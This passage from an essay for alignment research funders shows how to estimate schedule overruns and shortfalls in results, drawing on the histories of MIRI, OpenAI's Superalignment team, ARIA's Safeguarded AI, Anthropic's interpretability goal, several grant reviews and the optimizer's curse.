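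A few extreme overruns can pull the average well above the typical case. Marshall and Meckling's 22 unadjusted cost ratios have a mean of 6.5 but a median of only 1.8. Much of the gap comes from one missile that cost 57.6 times its first estimate. Without it, the mean is 4.1. Mansfield's figures for drug projects are averages, so the typical delay was probably shorter.

When there is a deadline, a funder needs to know how often projects finish within a certain multiple of the promised time. Suppose the lie detector would take a year to adopt and the deadline is five years away. The team has four years to finish a two-year project, so the tool will be ready in time if k is 2 or less. Seven of the nine projects in the invented table met that condition, which gives a chance of about 78%. The funder couldn't get this figure from an average, and it would be the same whether the slowest project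 took three times as long as promised or thirty.

Past ratios are little help with promises that stretch over a decade or more. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Many of the forecasts were too vague to mark right or wrong, and few came with a stated level of confidence. An agenda with a 15-year plan has almost no reference class, so the funder should estimate k only for the results promised in the first few years.

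### A range for k

For an agenda that requires new research, k = 2 is a reasonable central estimate, with 1.5 as the optimistic case and 3 as the pessimistic one. The optimistic value matches the weapons data and the Treasury's upper figure for development projects. The central value is slightly above the average for new chemical entities, and the pessimistic value is close to the averages at the slower drug firm.

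The central estimate could be too high, because the drug figures are averages and a few very late projects may have inflated them. It could also be too low, because alignment research often starts from a less settled idea than a drug or a missile does, and published records tend to leave out projects that are still running late. How much each of these reasons matters is a judgement. The pessimistic figure is the least certain, because only the weapons study lists times for individual systems, and eight of its ten systems finished within 1.6 times the promised period.

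Work that mainly applies known methods, such as extending an existing test to new models, is closer to software engineering, so 1.3 is a fair central estimate and 2 a cautious one. Better evidence should override the range for either kind of work. This includes how past alignment projects performed against their dated plans and, most importantly, how the applicant's projects did. A team that has repeatedly delivered full results on schedule may deserve a k close to 1.

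The multiplier applies to an ordinary best estimate. If a team has already lengthened its schedule to allow for past delays, multiplying again would correct the same error twice, so the funder should ask how the team arrived at its date. The funder should also treat a date revised partway through the grant with some caution. Marshall and Meckling found that estimates improved as development went on, but Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues found that later cost estimates were not necessarily more accurate. Before trusting the new date, the funder can check whether the team has finished its early steps on time.

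The lie detector, promised in two years, would take four in the central case and six in the pessimistic one. If adoption takes another year, developers would start using it after five or seven years instead of three.

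## Dated alignment plans and what became of them

The range suggested for k, from 1.5 to 3 for an agenda that needs new research, comes from drug development, weapons programs and large public projects. A funder can't yet tell whether alignment researchers overrun by similar amounts, because few alignment plans have named a public date, and most of the well-known ones that did either stopped before the date or are still running. So far, these plans have seldom produced the promised result late, because somebody usually closes the team or changes the goal first.

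A plan can miss its date because the problem was harder than expected, because it lost support, or because its leaders changed strategy. A funder should record which of these happened, because a new donor can protect an agenda from a loss of support by guaranteeing the money but can't make the problem easier.

### MIRI's technical research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has the longest record. In June 2014, MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) set out priorities for the rest of that year. MIRI planned to do less public outreach, finish a few strategy projects and invest more in technical research on "Friendly AI", its name at the time for AI that reliably benefits people. The technical work produced a visible result on time, a research agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, which MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced on 23 December.

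The agenda in MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* had no finishing date. Nobody knew how highly capable AI would be designed, so MIRI set out to develop "the basic conceptual tools and theory" that engineers would later need. The topics included how an AI system should model a world that it is part of, and how it should make decisions. In 2016, MIRI researchers published one of the clearest results, logical induction, which is a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It was a real advance on one of the agenda's questions, but this kind of work has not yet affected how companies build large AI systems, as Resolution acknowledges of nonprofit alignment theory in general.

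In 2017 MIRI began a second programme, most of which it kept private, to find new foundations for AI that would make it easier to understand and align than the usual training methods do. The researchers hoped eventually to build a minimal aligned system that could prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. MIRI published no date for this either. In December 2020 it said that the programme had "largely failed", because its leaders no longer had enough hope in the approach to keep it as their main effort. The problem was harder than MIRI had hoped, and a shortage of money doesn't explain the failure. Earlier in 2020, Open Philanthropy had awarded MIRI about $7.7 million over two years.

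MIRI announced another change of strategy in January 2024. Policy and communications would probably take priority over research, reversing its decision ten years earlier to cut back outreach and concentrate on technical work. The reason was again the difficulty of the problem, as MIRI doubted that alignment research could succeed in the time it thought was left.

A funder can't calculate k for either research programme, because MIRI never promised a finishing date. MIRI gave up on the second programme after about three and a half years. If a funder had asked in 2017 how long MIRI would continue without results, outsiders could have checked whether MIRI kept to its answer. They had almost no other way to judge progress, because the work was private.

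### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI made a much more precise promise in July 2023, when it announced a new team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team's goal, stated in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. According to a footnote, solving the problem would require evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community.

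The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a human one, then run it on a very large amount of computing power. The team would first need a way to train AI on tasks that people find hard to judge. It would also need to search the resulting model for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. Finally, the team would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

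This announcement contains more of what a funder needs than most alignment proposals do, including a result, a date and a test that someone else would apply. But it gives no date for a first useful result, so nobody outside OpenAI could have said after one year whether the team was on schedule.

OpenAI also promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over the four years. This was a fixed quantity, so its share of the company's total would shrink as OpenAI bought more. If the total doubled every year, the share would fall to 2.5% by July 2026.

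OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months into a four-year plan, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote when he left that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never given the team the share of computing power it promised. The plan therefore failed mainly because the team lost support. The problem may also have been too hard to solve in four years, but the team was disbanded too early to tell.

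In December 2023, the team published a paper on what it called weak-to-strong generalization. It had a small, weak model label examples, then trained a much stronger model, GPT-4, on those labels, mistakes included. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed about as well as GPT-3.5, which is well above the level of the small model. The experiment was a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The result is useful but early, and a long way from a solution. Part of the research continued at Anthropic, which Leike later joined to work on similar problems.

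### From the Open Agency Architecture to Safeguarded AI

David Dalrymple, a mathematician and software engineer who writes as davidad, proposed the Open Agency Architecture in December 2022. People and AI systems would together build a mathematical model of the relevant parts of the world and write down which outcomes to avoid. An AI would then look for a plan of action, and a separate program would check a proof that the plan was very likely to avoid those outcomes.

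The proposal in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* depended on four hypotheses, which davidad called "quite plausible". The world model had to be accurate enough. People had to be able to understand a list of harms complete enough to ensure safety. Checking the proofs had to become feasible soon enough for a coalition to adopt the approach. Developers had to be able to train AI systems that stop at a set time without making their influence permanent. If each hypothesis had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 24%.

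In April 2023, Kolly and Segerie published *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which included a roadmap with a date for each stage. Dalrymple proofread the article.

| Stage | Date in the roadmap | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research projects | Third quarter of 2023 | Missed, and the main theory is still in progress |
| First projects inside AI companies | Fourth quarter of 2023 | Bypassed when Dalrymple obtained government funding |
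| AI companies formally agree to invest more | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | Early date missed |
| International consortium builds the system | 2029 | Not yet due, but no longer the programme's main aim |

Kolly and Segerie's roadmap gave dates for what would happen if things went "as fast as possible", so it was a best-case schedule. In Buehler and colleagues' study, only 11% of thesis students finished by their best-case date. Missing a best-case date is weak evidence of how far a normal estimate would have slipped.

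One of the two authors later reviewed the roadmap and judged the project on track in building support but behind on technical work. Of four early research tasks, the central piece of theory was in progress and two had not been done. Ordinary progress in AI had mostly accomplished the fourth, training language models to write formal models of simple systems. The reviewer was most concerned that nobody had built a prototype. *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency* had proposed an open-source one in May 2023, but the reviewer knew of no public result.

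It was also unclear what the missing prototype was supposed to be. The roadmap called it an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", after a theory of decisions under kinds of uncertainty that no single probability distribution can describe. A reader who had spent six months studying the theory replied that the phrase was impossible to interpret, and that the theory's originator couldn't guess its meaning either. Another reader suggested that it meant a demonstration of the whole approach inside a video game. A funder would have had to ask what the milestone meant before judging whether it had been met.

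The roadmap allowed about five months, from April to September 2023, for the central piece of theory, a common mathematical language for combining models of very different systems, such as a power grid and an epidemic. In May 2026, after 37 months, the theory was still one of the programme's aims, so the ratio of actual to promised time is already about seven. It will be about ten if the theory is finished when the programme ends in December 2027. This is the only such ratio that anyone can calculate from this history, and it exaggerates the problem, because the five months were a best case and the theory became more ambitious once there was money for a large team of mathematicians. Very short estimates also tend to have the largest proportional overruns, as Mansfield found with drugs.

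The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research, made Dalrymple a programme director and backed a £59 million programme to develop the idea. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) promised a "compelling proof-of-concept demonstration" by the end of the programme. AI would outperform existing operations and be more robust in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, and using it throughout that field would have to be worth billions of pounds.

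The demonstration would rely on what Dalrymple called a gatekeeper. Ordinary safety tests try a model on a limited set of questions, so they can miss failures that other questions would reveal. A gatekeeper would require proof that the probability of unsafe behaviour is at most some set limit in every plausible situation in which the AI might start work. One example in the programme thesis sets the limit at one in 10,000 for harm to anyone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. A powerful AI would search for the proof and a small, trusted program would check it, so nobody would have to trust the AI.

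Dalrymple divided the work into three parts: tools for writing and checking the models and proofs, machine learning to train AI that could pass the checks, and applications. Success in any part would be valuable, but the largest benefit would come only from success in all three, which would show a "viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI". Dalrymple's most ambitious hope was that the approach could make powerful AI safe in less than 15 years while still delivering more than 5% of its economic value. Companies and governments might then agree to wait for it.

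ARIA has since changed two of the three parts. Its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* offered a single £18 million grant for the machine learning work, with applications due by 1 October 2025, but ARIA then cancelled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would probably soon exist anyway. Dalrymple had also expected to reject every applicant, but had not thought of ending the competition until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping it immediately.

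ARIA then changed the programme's applications, dropping a planned round of funding for AI that controls physical systems and turning mainly to cybersecurity. ARIA had originally assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but faster progress proved this wrong, according to the programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple handed over to Nora Ammann in 2026 after almost three years as director (ARIA, 2026).

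Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* set out the revised plan in May 2026. The £18 million went to the tools. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with software that has a mathematical proof of its security. The end date is still December 2027. ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertises a further round, with decisions due by 30 November 2026. Teams in that round will work in eight-week cycles while an outside partner attacks each system they build.

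If ARIA delivers several pieces of proven software in December 2027, the programme will have finished on time (k = 1) under both the 2024 and 2026 plans. The payoff will be good by the 2026 plan, but the programme will lack the demonstration that, under the 2024 plan, was supposed to persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. A funder should compare the result with the 2024 plan, because that is what ARIA chose to fund, and count the missing demonstration in f.

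A low f on the original promise doesn't mean that ARIA was wrong to change course. Keeping to the plan would have meant wasting £18 million on abilities that AI companies were about to produce anyway. The change shows that even a three-and-a-half-year plan can become outdated before it ends, without any delay by the researchers, if AI advances faster than the plan assumed.

### Plans that are still running

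John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, published *The Plan* in December 2021 and has posted updates around the end of each year since. The plan was to clear up basic confusions about what an agent is, and then to build AI that correctly learns human values. Wentworth gave it a better than even chance of working in time and put the median date for advanced AI 10 to 15 years away. That estimate puts the deadline, D, between 2031 and 2036, but it isn't a promised date for the plan's results, so it can't be used to calculate k.

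Wentworth's yearly posts still help a funder, because they show whether he continues to believe in the approach and how his emphasis has shifted, in this case towards using the theory to interpret neural networks. They would help more if each one listed two or three results he expected by the next post.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set a firmer date in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. Amodei said that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The goal is due within four weeks if "by 2027" means before the year begins, or a year later if it means by the end of 2027.

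The wording also leaves open who decides what counts as a problem and how many misses are compatible with "reliably". Anthropic already uses interpretability when it checks new models before release, but that alone doesn't show that the method finds most problems. Someone could settle whether it does by planting known faults in several models and asking a team that hasn't seen them to find more than half using interpretability. Anthropic and outside researchers should agree on such a test before the date, or they may disagree afterwards about whether the company reached its goal.

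In the same essay, Amodei makes a more cautious forecast: he would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years. The goal allowed at most two years and eight months. If the two statements describe roughly the same achievement, the bet allows 1.9 to 3.7 times as long as the goal. A funder shouldn't apply k to the five-to-ten-year forecast, because Amodei seems to have already made some allowance for delay.

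### Plans that met their date

Plans that succeed on schedule are harder to find, partly because people rarely write about why a project finished on time. MIRI's 2014 agenda is one example. Another comes from the Open Agency Architecture roadmap, which called for a position paper with several well-known authors to prepare for the agreement between AI companies in late 2024 or 2025. Dalrymple and colleagues published such a paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, in May 2024, months before the earliest date planned for the agreement. Its authors included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI.

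The International AI Safety Report is a third case, although it reviews existing research and covers far more than alignment. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to inform later summits. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, and the full report in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The team had a fixed outside deadline, which also helped most of the students in Buehler and colleagues' research hand in coursework on time.

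These on-time results are all documents that experts could write from what they already knew. This is consistent with the lower multiplier for work that applies known methods, but it doesn't support k = 1 for an agenda that needs new theory.

### What the cases show about k

| Plan | Promise | Date promised | Position in December 2026 | Main cause of any miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, mid-2014 | More technical research | End of 2014 | Met, with a published agenda | None |
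| MIRI, 2014 agenda | Basic theory for aligning capable AI | None | Some results, and lower priority since 2024 | Harder problem, then changed strategy |
| MIRI, 2017 programme | New foundations for AI that is easier to align | None | "Largely failed" by 2020 | Harder problem |
| Superalignment | Solve the core technical challenges | July 2027 | Disbanded in May 2024 | Lost support |
| Open Agency Architecture | Early research results | September 2023 | Missed | Harder problem and a best-case schedule |
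| Position paper for the architecture | Well-known authors back the approach | Late 2024 or 2025 | Met in May 2024 | None |
| Safeguarded AI | AI outperforms existing operations with a safety guarantee | End of 2027 | Running with a changed goal | Changed strategy |
| *The Plan* | AI that learns human values | None (2031 to 2036 implied) | Running | None yet |
| Anthropic's interpretability goal | Reliably detect most model problems | "By 2027" | Not yet due | None yet |

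A funder can't estimate k from this table, because only two of the plans set a date for a result that required a discovery and have since missed that date or stopped. They are the early stage of the Open Agency Architecture, whose ratio is about seven and still rising, and Superalignment, which has no ratio.

Two failures are weak evidence even about how often such plans succeed. If half of all such plans delivered on time, two plans would both fail 25% of the time, compared with 81% if only a tenth did. The two failures are therefore about three times as likely under the lower success rate, which should move a funder's opinion somewhat towards that rate but not settle it.

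The evidence is weaker still because failed plans tend to become better known than successful ones. Suppose half of all dated plans succeed, but a failure is three times as likely as a success to become well known. Three quarters of the well-known plans will then be failures. Superalignment is famous partly because of how it ended, and a small team that delivered a modest tool on schedule in 2023 would probably not appear in any list like this one.

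The funder should therefore keep the range of 1.5 to 3 from other fields and not treat the ratio of seven as typical. That ratio is still a reason to take seriously the possibility of a much longer delay, especially when a proposal allows a few months for a new theory.

These cases say more about the risk that a plan stops. The six main research efforts ran for about 24 years in total up to December 2026, if the Open Agency Architecture and Safeguarded AI count as one effort:

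| Research effort | Years counted | Stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2014 agenda | 9.1 | Yes, in 2024 |
| MIRI's 2017 programme | About 3.5 | Yes, in 2020 |
| Superalignment | 0.9 | Yes, in 2024 |
| Open Agency Architecture and Safeguarded AI | 4.0 | No |
| *The Plan* | 5.0 | No |
| Anthropic's interpretability goal | 1.6 | No |

Three stops in 24 years of work is one every eight years. If that rate stayed constant, a four-year agenda would have about a 40% chance of stopping before it finished. This calculation includes the plans that are still running. Counting ARIA's change of goal in November 2025 as a stop would raise the chance to about 50%.

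With only three stops, the 95% interval for the chance of stopping within four years is very wide, from 10% to 77%. The central estimate is still plausible because it is close to the third of US government-funded projects at small firms that stopped before they were technically complete. A funder with no better information could assume that between a third and a half of ambitious four-year agendas will stop or change their goal before the end.

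### How to count a plan that stopped early

A plan that stops before its end date gives almost no evidence about delay. Superalignment stopped after 21% of its four years, which shows only that k, the ratio of time needed to time planned, was above 0.21. A plan that stops after its end date is more informative. If a two-year project closes after three years without a result, it would have needed more than three years to finish, so k was above 1.5.

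The simplest way to treat abandoned plans, suggested for abandoned projects in other fields, is to leave them out of k and count them as zeros in f. Alignment plans need some adjustments to this rule because stopped work often leaves something behind.

One 2026 dataset on the history of AI safety contains 323 documented events from 2005 to June 2026, sorted into 18 research directions. It suggests that a direction rarely ends completely. More often, other researchers absorb it into their work or it continues with less attention. At organisations, the dataset records 11 changes of focus and 3 closures.

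The clearest example of absorption is reward modelling, which trains one AI system to predict which outputs people will prefer so that it can help train another. The dataset records no separate event for reward modelling after 2017, but it became part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way to train chatbots. A search for papers on that method and its close relatives found 25 from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. Theoretical work of the kind MIRI pursued faded, though researchers still publish papers on it. The only late event recorded for it is MIRI's change of strategy in 2024.

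The dataset can't show how often each outcome occurs, because the number of events depends on how much its compiler recorded, and the compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones. A direction with no recent event in the dataset may still be active. The paper counts exaggerate growth because they come from keyword searches that grew broader over time. Whether a direction was absorbed or faded is the compiler's interpretation, and absorption into commercial products doesn't prove that a method made AI safer.

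A project's ideas can outlast the project, so funders should give it credit for results that other people went on to use, such as a published method or a data set. They shouldn't credit it with everything that happened later in the same field, because other researchers would have done much of that work anyway. On this basis, Superalignment should score above zero for its experiments on weak supervision, but far below what OpenAI promised.

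The cause of the stop also affects how well a past case predicts a new one:

- **Harder problem:** The funder should keep the case in full, because more money or a better host would probably not have changed the outcome.
- **Lost support:** The case is relevant if someone other than the funder controls the staff, computing power or access that the new project needs. A funder that can guarantee all of these may leave the case out.
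- **Changed strategy:** The funder should find out why. If the leaders had lost hope in the approach, the case belongs with the harder problems. If AI progress made the work unnecessary, the new agenda may face the same risk, and the funder should ask which parts of it AI companies are likely to produce anyway.

Suppose a funder has records of ten similar projects. Six finished and delivered 60% of the promised benefit on average. Four stopped early and left partial results worth 10%. The average share of the promised benefit delivered is then f = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40. If two of the four stopped only because a company withdrew its support, and the funder can rule that out for the new project, it can leave those two out of the comparison. Six of the remaining eight finished, so f rises to 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1, or about 0.48. The funder should make this adjustment only with a written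 commitment from whoever controls the resources, because OpenAI's public promise of computing power was not enough to protect its own team.

Stopping early also costs less than stopping late, provided the funder gets the unspent money back. ARIA had paid a handful of teams to prepare proposals for the machine learning grant, but it cancelled the competition before awarding the £18 million, which was 31% of the programme's budget. Counting that money as a cost of the original plan would make the plan look worse than it was, since ARIA could use it for something else. If a donor had paid it all to one team at the start, much of it might have been spent by the time the plan changed.

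## Estimating the shortfall in results from grant records

A funder estimating the payoff fraction, f, from past grants will seldom find a record of the grants' benefits. Records more often show whether the grants reached their milestones, whether an outsider thought they went well, or how much money the grantees raised afterwards. Three public records each cover one of these.

The size of the shortfall also depends on whose expectation the funder compares the result with. Applicants tend to promise the most. The funder's staff often discount that promise before writing their own forecast, so a grant can match the staff's forecast and still deliver much less than the proposal said.

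### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

Staff at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, often attach predictions to the grants they recommend. For example, they gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) covers 2,850 such predictions across all the foundation's causes, from farm animal welfare to AI. Staff had marked 743 of them true or false, and 382 of those (51%) were true.

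Staff had thought many of the events unlikely, so that 51% isn't a success rate. A fairer test compares how often events happened with how likely staff had thought they were.

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
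| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

Staff gave 373 events a better than even chance, and 254 of them happened. The midpoints of the staff's probability bands imply that 252 would happen, and the tops of the bands imply 271. Results for these events therefore fell short of the forecasts by at most 6%.

The exception is the last row, where staff were nearly certain and only five of eight events happened. This suggests that staff were overconfident, because if each event had an independent 95% chance, three or more failures in eight would occur less than 1% of the time. Eight predictions are too few to tell how overconfident they were, since Prieto's method gives a 90% interval from about 35% to 83% for the true rate.

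Prieto also reported a Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217, only a little better than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%.

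The score has three parts, which show where the weakness lies:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + b(1 − b)

Here b is the share of forecast events that happened. Miscalibration is the gap between stated confidence and actual frequency. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. For Open Philanthropy, b(1 − b) is 0.250 and resolution is 0.037, which leaves about 0.004 for miscalibration. Staff knew how uncertain they were, but they could seldom tell which grants would reach their milestones. Their forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation in outcomes (0.037 divided by 0.250). Prieto suggests that resolution was low because staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

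Forecasts about distant events were about as accurate as forecasts about near ones. This is weak evidence that long-term research is predictable, because staff chose their own questions and may have avoided distant events that seemed hard to forecast. Only 13% of the predictions were about events four or more years away.

The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and could have given unclear cases the benefit of the doubt. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, mostly because staff wait until a grant comes up for renewal. If those are included, the share that came true could be anywhere from 31% to 71%. The record still suggests that a funder's considered forecasts about milestones need little further discounting, but it doesn't show how far grantees fell short of their own proposals.

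### A review of Long-Term Future Fund grants

The Long-Term Future Fund makes mostly small grants for work on risks to humanity's long-term future, including AI. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed grants from two funding rounds after the grantees had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched Google and two online forums for each grantee and judged the grant's results against what the fund had hoped for.

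| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations. That is a success rate of 48% if the six grants with little information count as failures, and 65% if the funder leaves them out. Measured by money, the gap is wider, from 41% to 63%, because those six grants were larger than average.

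Neither treatment is quite right. Sempere at first assumed that grantees with no visible output had failed, but follow-up enquiries showed that some had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. If two of the six had succeeded, the success rate would be 57%. The sample is also small, so even the 65% estimate has a 95% interval from about 41% to 83%.

Converting a success rate into the payoff fraction f requires assuming how much of its expected benefit each grant delivered. Suppose a grant that met or beat expectations delivered all of it, a disappointing one delivered half, and an unsuccessful one delivered nothing. Then f is 0.54 if the six obscure grants delivered nothing and 0.74 if they are excluded. If the six best grants each delivered one and a half times the expected benefit, those figures rise to 0.67 and 0.91. The estimate therefore depends about as much on how a funder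 scores the best grants as on how it treats the obscure ones.

Sempere worked alone, left out five grants because of conflicts of interest, and published only two of the individual assessments, one of a grant to Robert Miles for videos about AI alignment and one of a grant to a community centre in Moscow. Average views of Miles's videos rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated his grant more successful than expected, but noted that its real value depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or wider social change. Neither grant was for alignment research, so the review is better evidence about how speculative small grants turn out than about how alignment agendas do.

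### Manifund's 53-fold return

Manifund gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who choose which grants to make. In August 2023, some regrantors gave Timaeus $143,000, its first funding. Manifund (2026) calculated that if Timaeus had been a company and this money an investment in it, the investment would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than Manifund's total regranting budget to date of $5.2 million.

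Manifund credited Timaeus with $32 million, which is 20% of the $160 million that Resolution received after Timaeus merged into it. Manifund then divided the $32 million by the $599,700 that Timaeus had raised from all sources in 2023. This calculation treats each year's donations as one funding round and assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same share of itself each year.

The result depends heavily on the 20% of the grant credited to Timaeus. Manifund called this share conservative, since about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. Crediting Timaeus with half would make the return 133-fold, and 5% would make it 13-fold. With the share kept at 20%, counting only the unconditional $108 million would make the return 36-fold. Manifund also left out dilution, the fall in early investors' share each time a company sells more of itself. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in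 each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 53-fold return would be about 27-fold.

A better calculation would still measure fundraising. Resolution will spend the $160 million on research, so the money counts as a cost when judging whether the research was worth it. The return would still be 53-fold if Resolution never produced a useful result. The figure is some evidence of good judgement by Manifund's regrantors, because they backed a team that a much larger funder later wanted to fund. But that funder was also relying on a forecast and may have made the same mistakes.

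Timaeus is also a selected case. In a fundraising post, Manifund argued that a handful of good results is enough to justify the whole programme, since most of the benefit of giving comes from a few hits. This holds if the benefits of those hits are known to exceed the total cost of all the grants, including the failures, but a funder estimating an average f needs data on the failures too.

### Newer reviews

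These records cover little of the money now going into the field. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team alone made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from the training programme MATS. That is nearly 190 times the sum in Sempere's review.

The best recent evidence comes from global health. GiveWell, which recommends charities by estimated benefit per dollar, has begun publishing "lookbacks" that compare its original estimate for a grant with a later estimate. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) covered two grants, and *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) discussed one of those and three more.

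| Programme | Original estimate | Later estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash incentives for vaccination, Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 | 1.8 |
| Vitamin A supplements, Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 | 0.2 |
| Chlorine dispensers for drinking water | About half of people use them | About a sixth | 0.3 |
| Malaria nets, Democratic Republic of Congo | 25% fall in child mortality | Very close | About 1 |
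| Pneumonia treatment, Tanzania | Cost-effective enough to fund | About the same | About 1 |

The average ratio is about 0.9 and the median is 1, so GiveWell's estimates were roughly right on average and badly wrong on individual grants. GiveWell has since reported another large underestimate, for a flour fortification programme, in its *May 2026 updates* (2026). But these are a handful of grants that GiveWell chose to review, and a few more could easily change the average.

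GiveWell almost rejected the vaccination programme because its estimated value was close to GiveWell's funding threshold. The programme turned out to be about twice as good as expected, mainly because the cost per child fell from $40 to $20. The cost fell partly because Nigeria's currency lost value. A funder who had halved every estimate as a precaution would have missed one of its best grants.

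The charity's own monitoring found much higher use of the dispensers than independent surveys did. GiveWell concluded that the charity's staff had departed from the written procedure in several small ways, such as how they chose which households to visit, and that these errors compounded. An alignment funder who relies on grantees' progress reports could similarly overestimate results, even if the grantees report honestly.

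Later estimates can be wrong too. Within two weeks of publishing its first lookbacks, GiveWell found an error that had made it understate the deaths averted by its vaccination grants by nearly half. It raised the total for $120 million of funding from about 27,000 to about 45,000. Alignment funders have nothing comparable to the randomized trials and national health surveys that GiveWell can draw on.

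Reviews of research grants are less precise. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025) collected reports from two rounds of the blog's grant programme, which cost about $3 million and covered 73 projects in many fields. Many grantees didn't reply. After a year, the first grantee on the list had rated their project 8 out of 10 in *ACX Grants project updates*, where 5 meant "about as well as expected", but they sent no report two years later. The blog's author was most unsure about the science grants, because many had produced papers but few had clearly changed anything.

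The Long-Term Future Fund's own grantmakers also had trouble judging whether grants succeeded. Over 16 months, the fund paid out 327 grants, and 52 grantees asked not to have a public report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Even with hindsight, one grantmaker was "a bit confused" about how pleased to be with a $71,000 grant for work on the regulation of prediction markets. Any estimate of a grant's payoff fraction is little more than a guess if the person who made the grant can't say whether it succeeded.

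### Why the most promising proposals disappoint

A funder who picks the proposals with the highest estimated value should expect them to deliver less than estimated, even if no applicant exaggerates. Smith and Winkler proved this in *The optimizer's curse* (2006) for any choice based on imperfect estimates. Each estimate contains some error due to luck, and picking the highest estimates tends to select proposals whose errors were in their favour.

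*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a person who chooses it can expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, and the paper puts it at about two standard deviations for 30.

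Suppose a funder has 30 proposals, each with a true value of 1, and estimates their value with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. The proposal with the highest estimate will look worth about 2 but will deliver 1. Its f is about 0.5, even though the estimates were unbiased and the team delivered the proposal's full true value.

The effect persists when a funder makes many grants. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted about 37% of applications in the period Bergal and colleagues covered. If all the applications had been equally good, the estimates for the accepted ones would have been too high by an average of about one standard deviation.

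Real proposals differ in quality, which reduces the disappointment, though by less than Smith and Winkler first thought. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, a funder picks the best of them 73% of the time. The original paper put the expected disappointment in that case at 0.22, but Smith and Winkler raised it to 0.54 in a 2007 correction after finding an error in their simulation. When the values are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

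The funder may still have chosen well, but the estimate of what the choice will achieve is too high, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). A funder can ignore this error when only picking the best of several equally uncertain proposals, but not when deciding whether the best one is good enough to fund.

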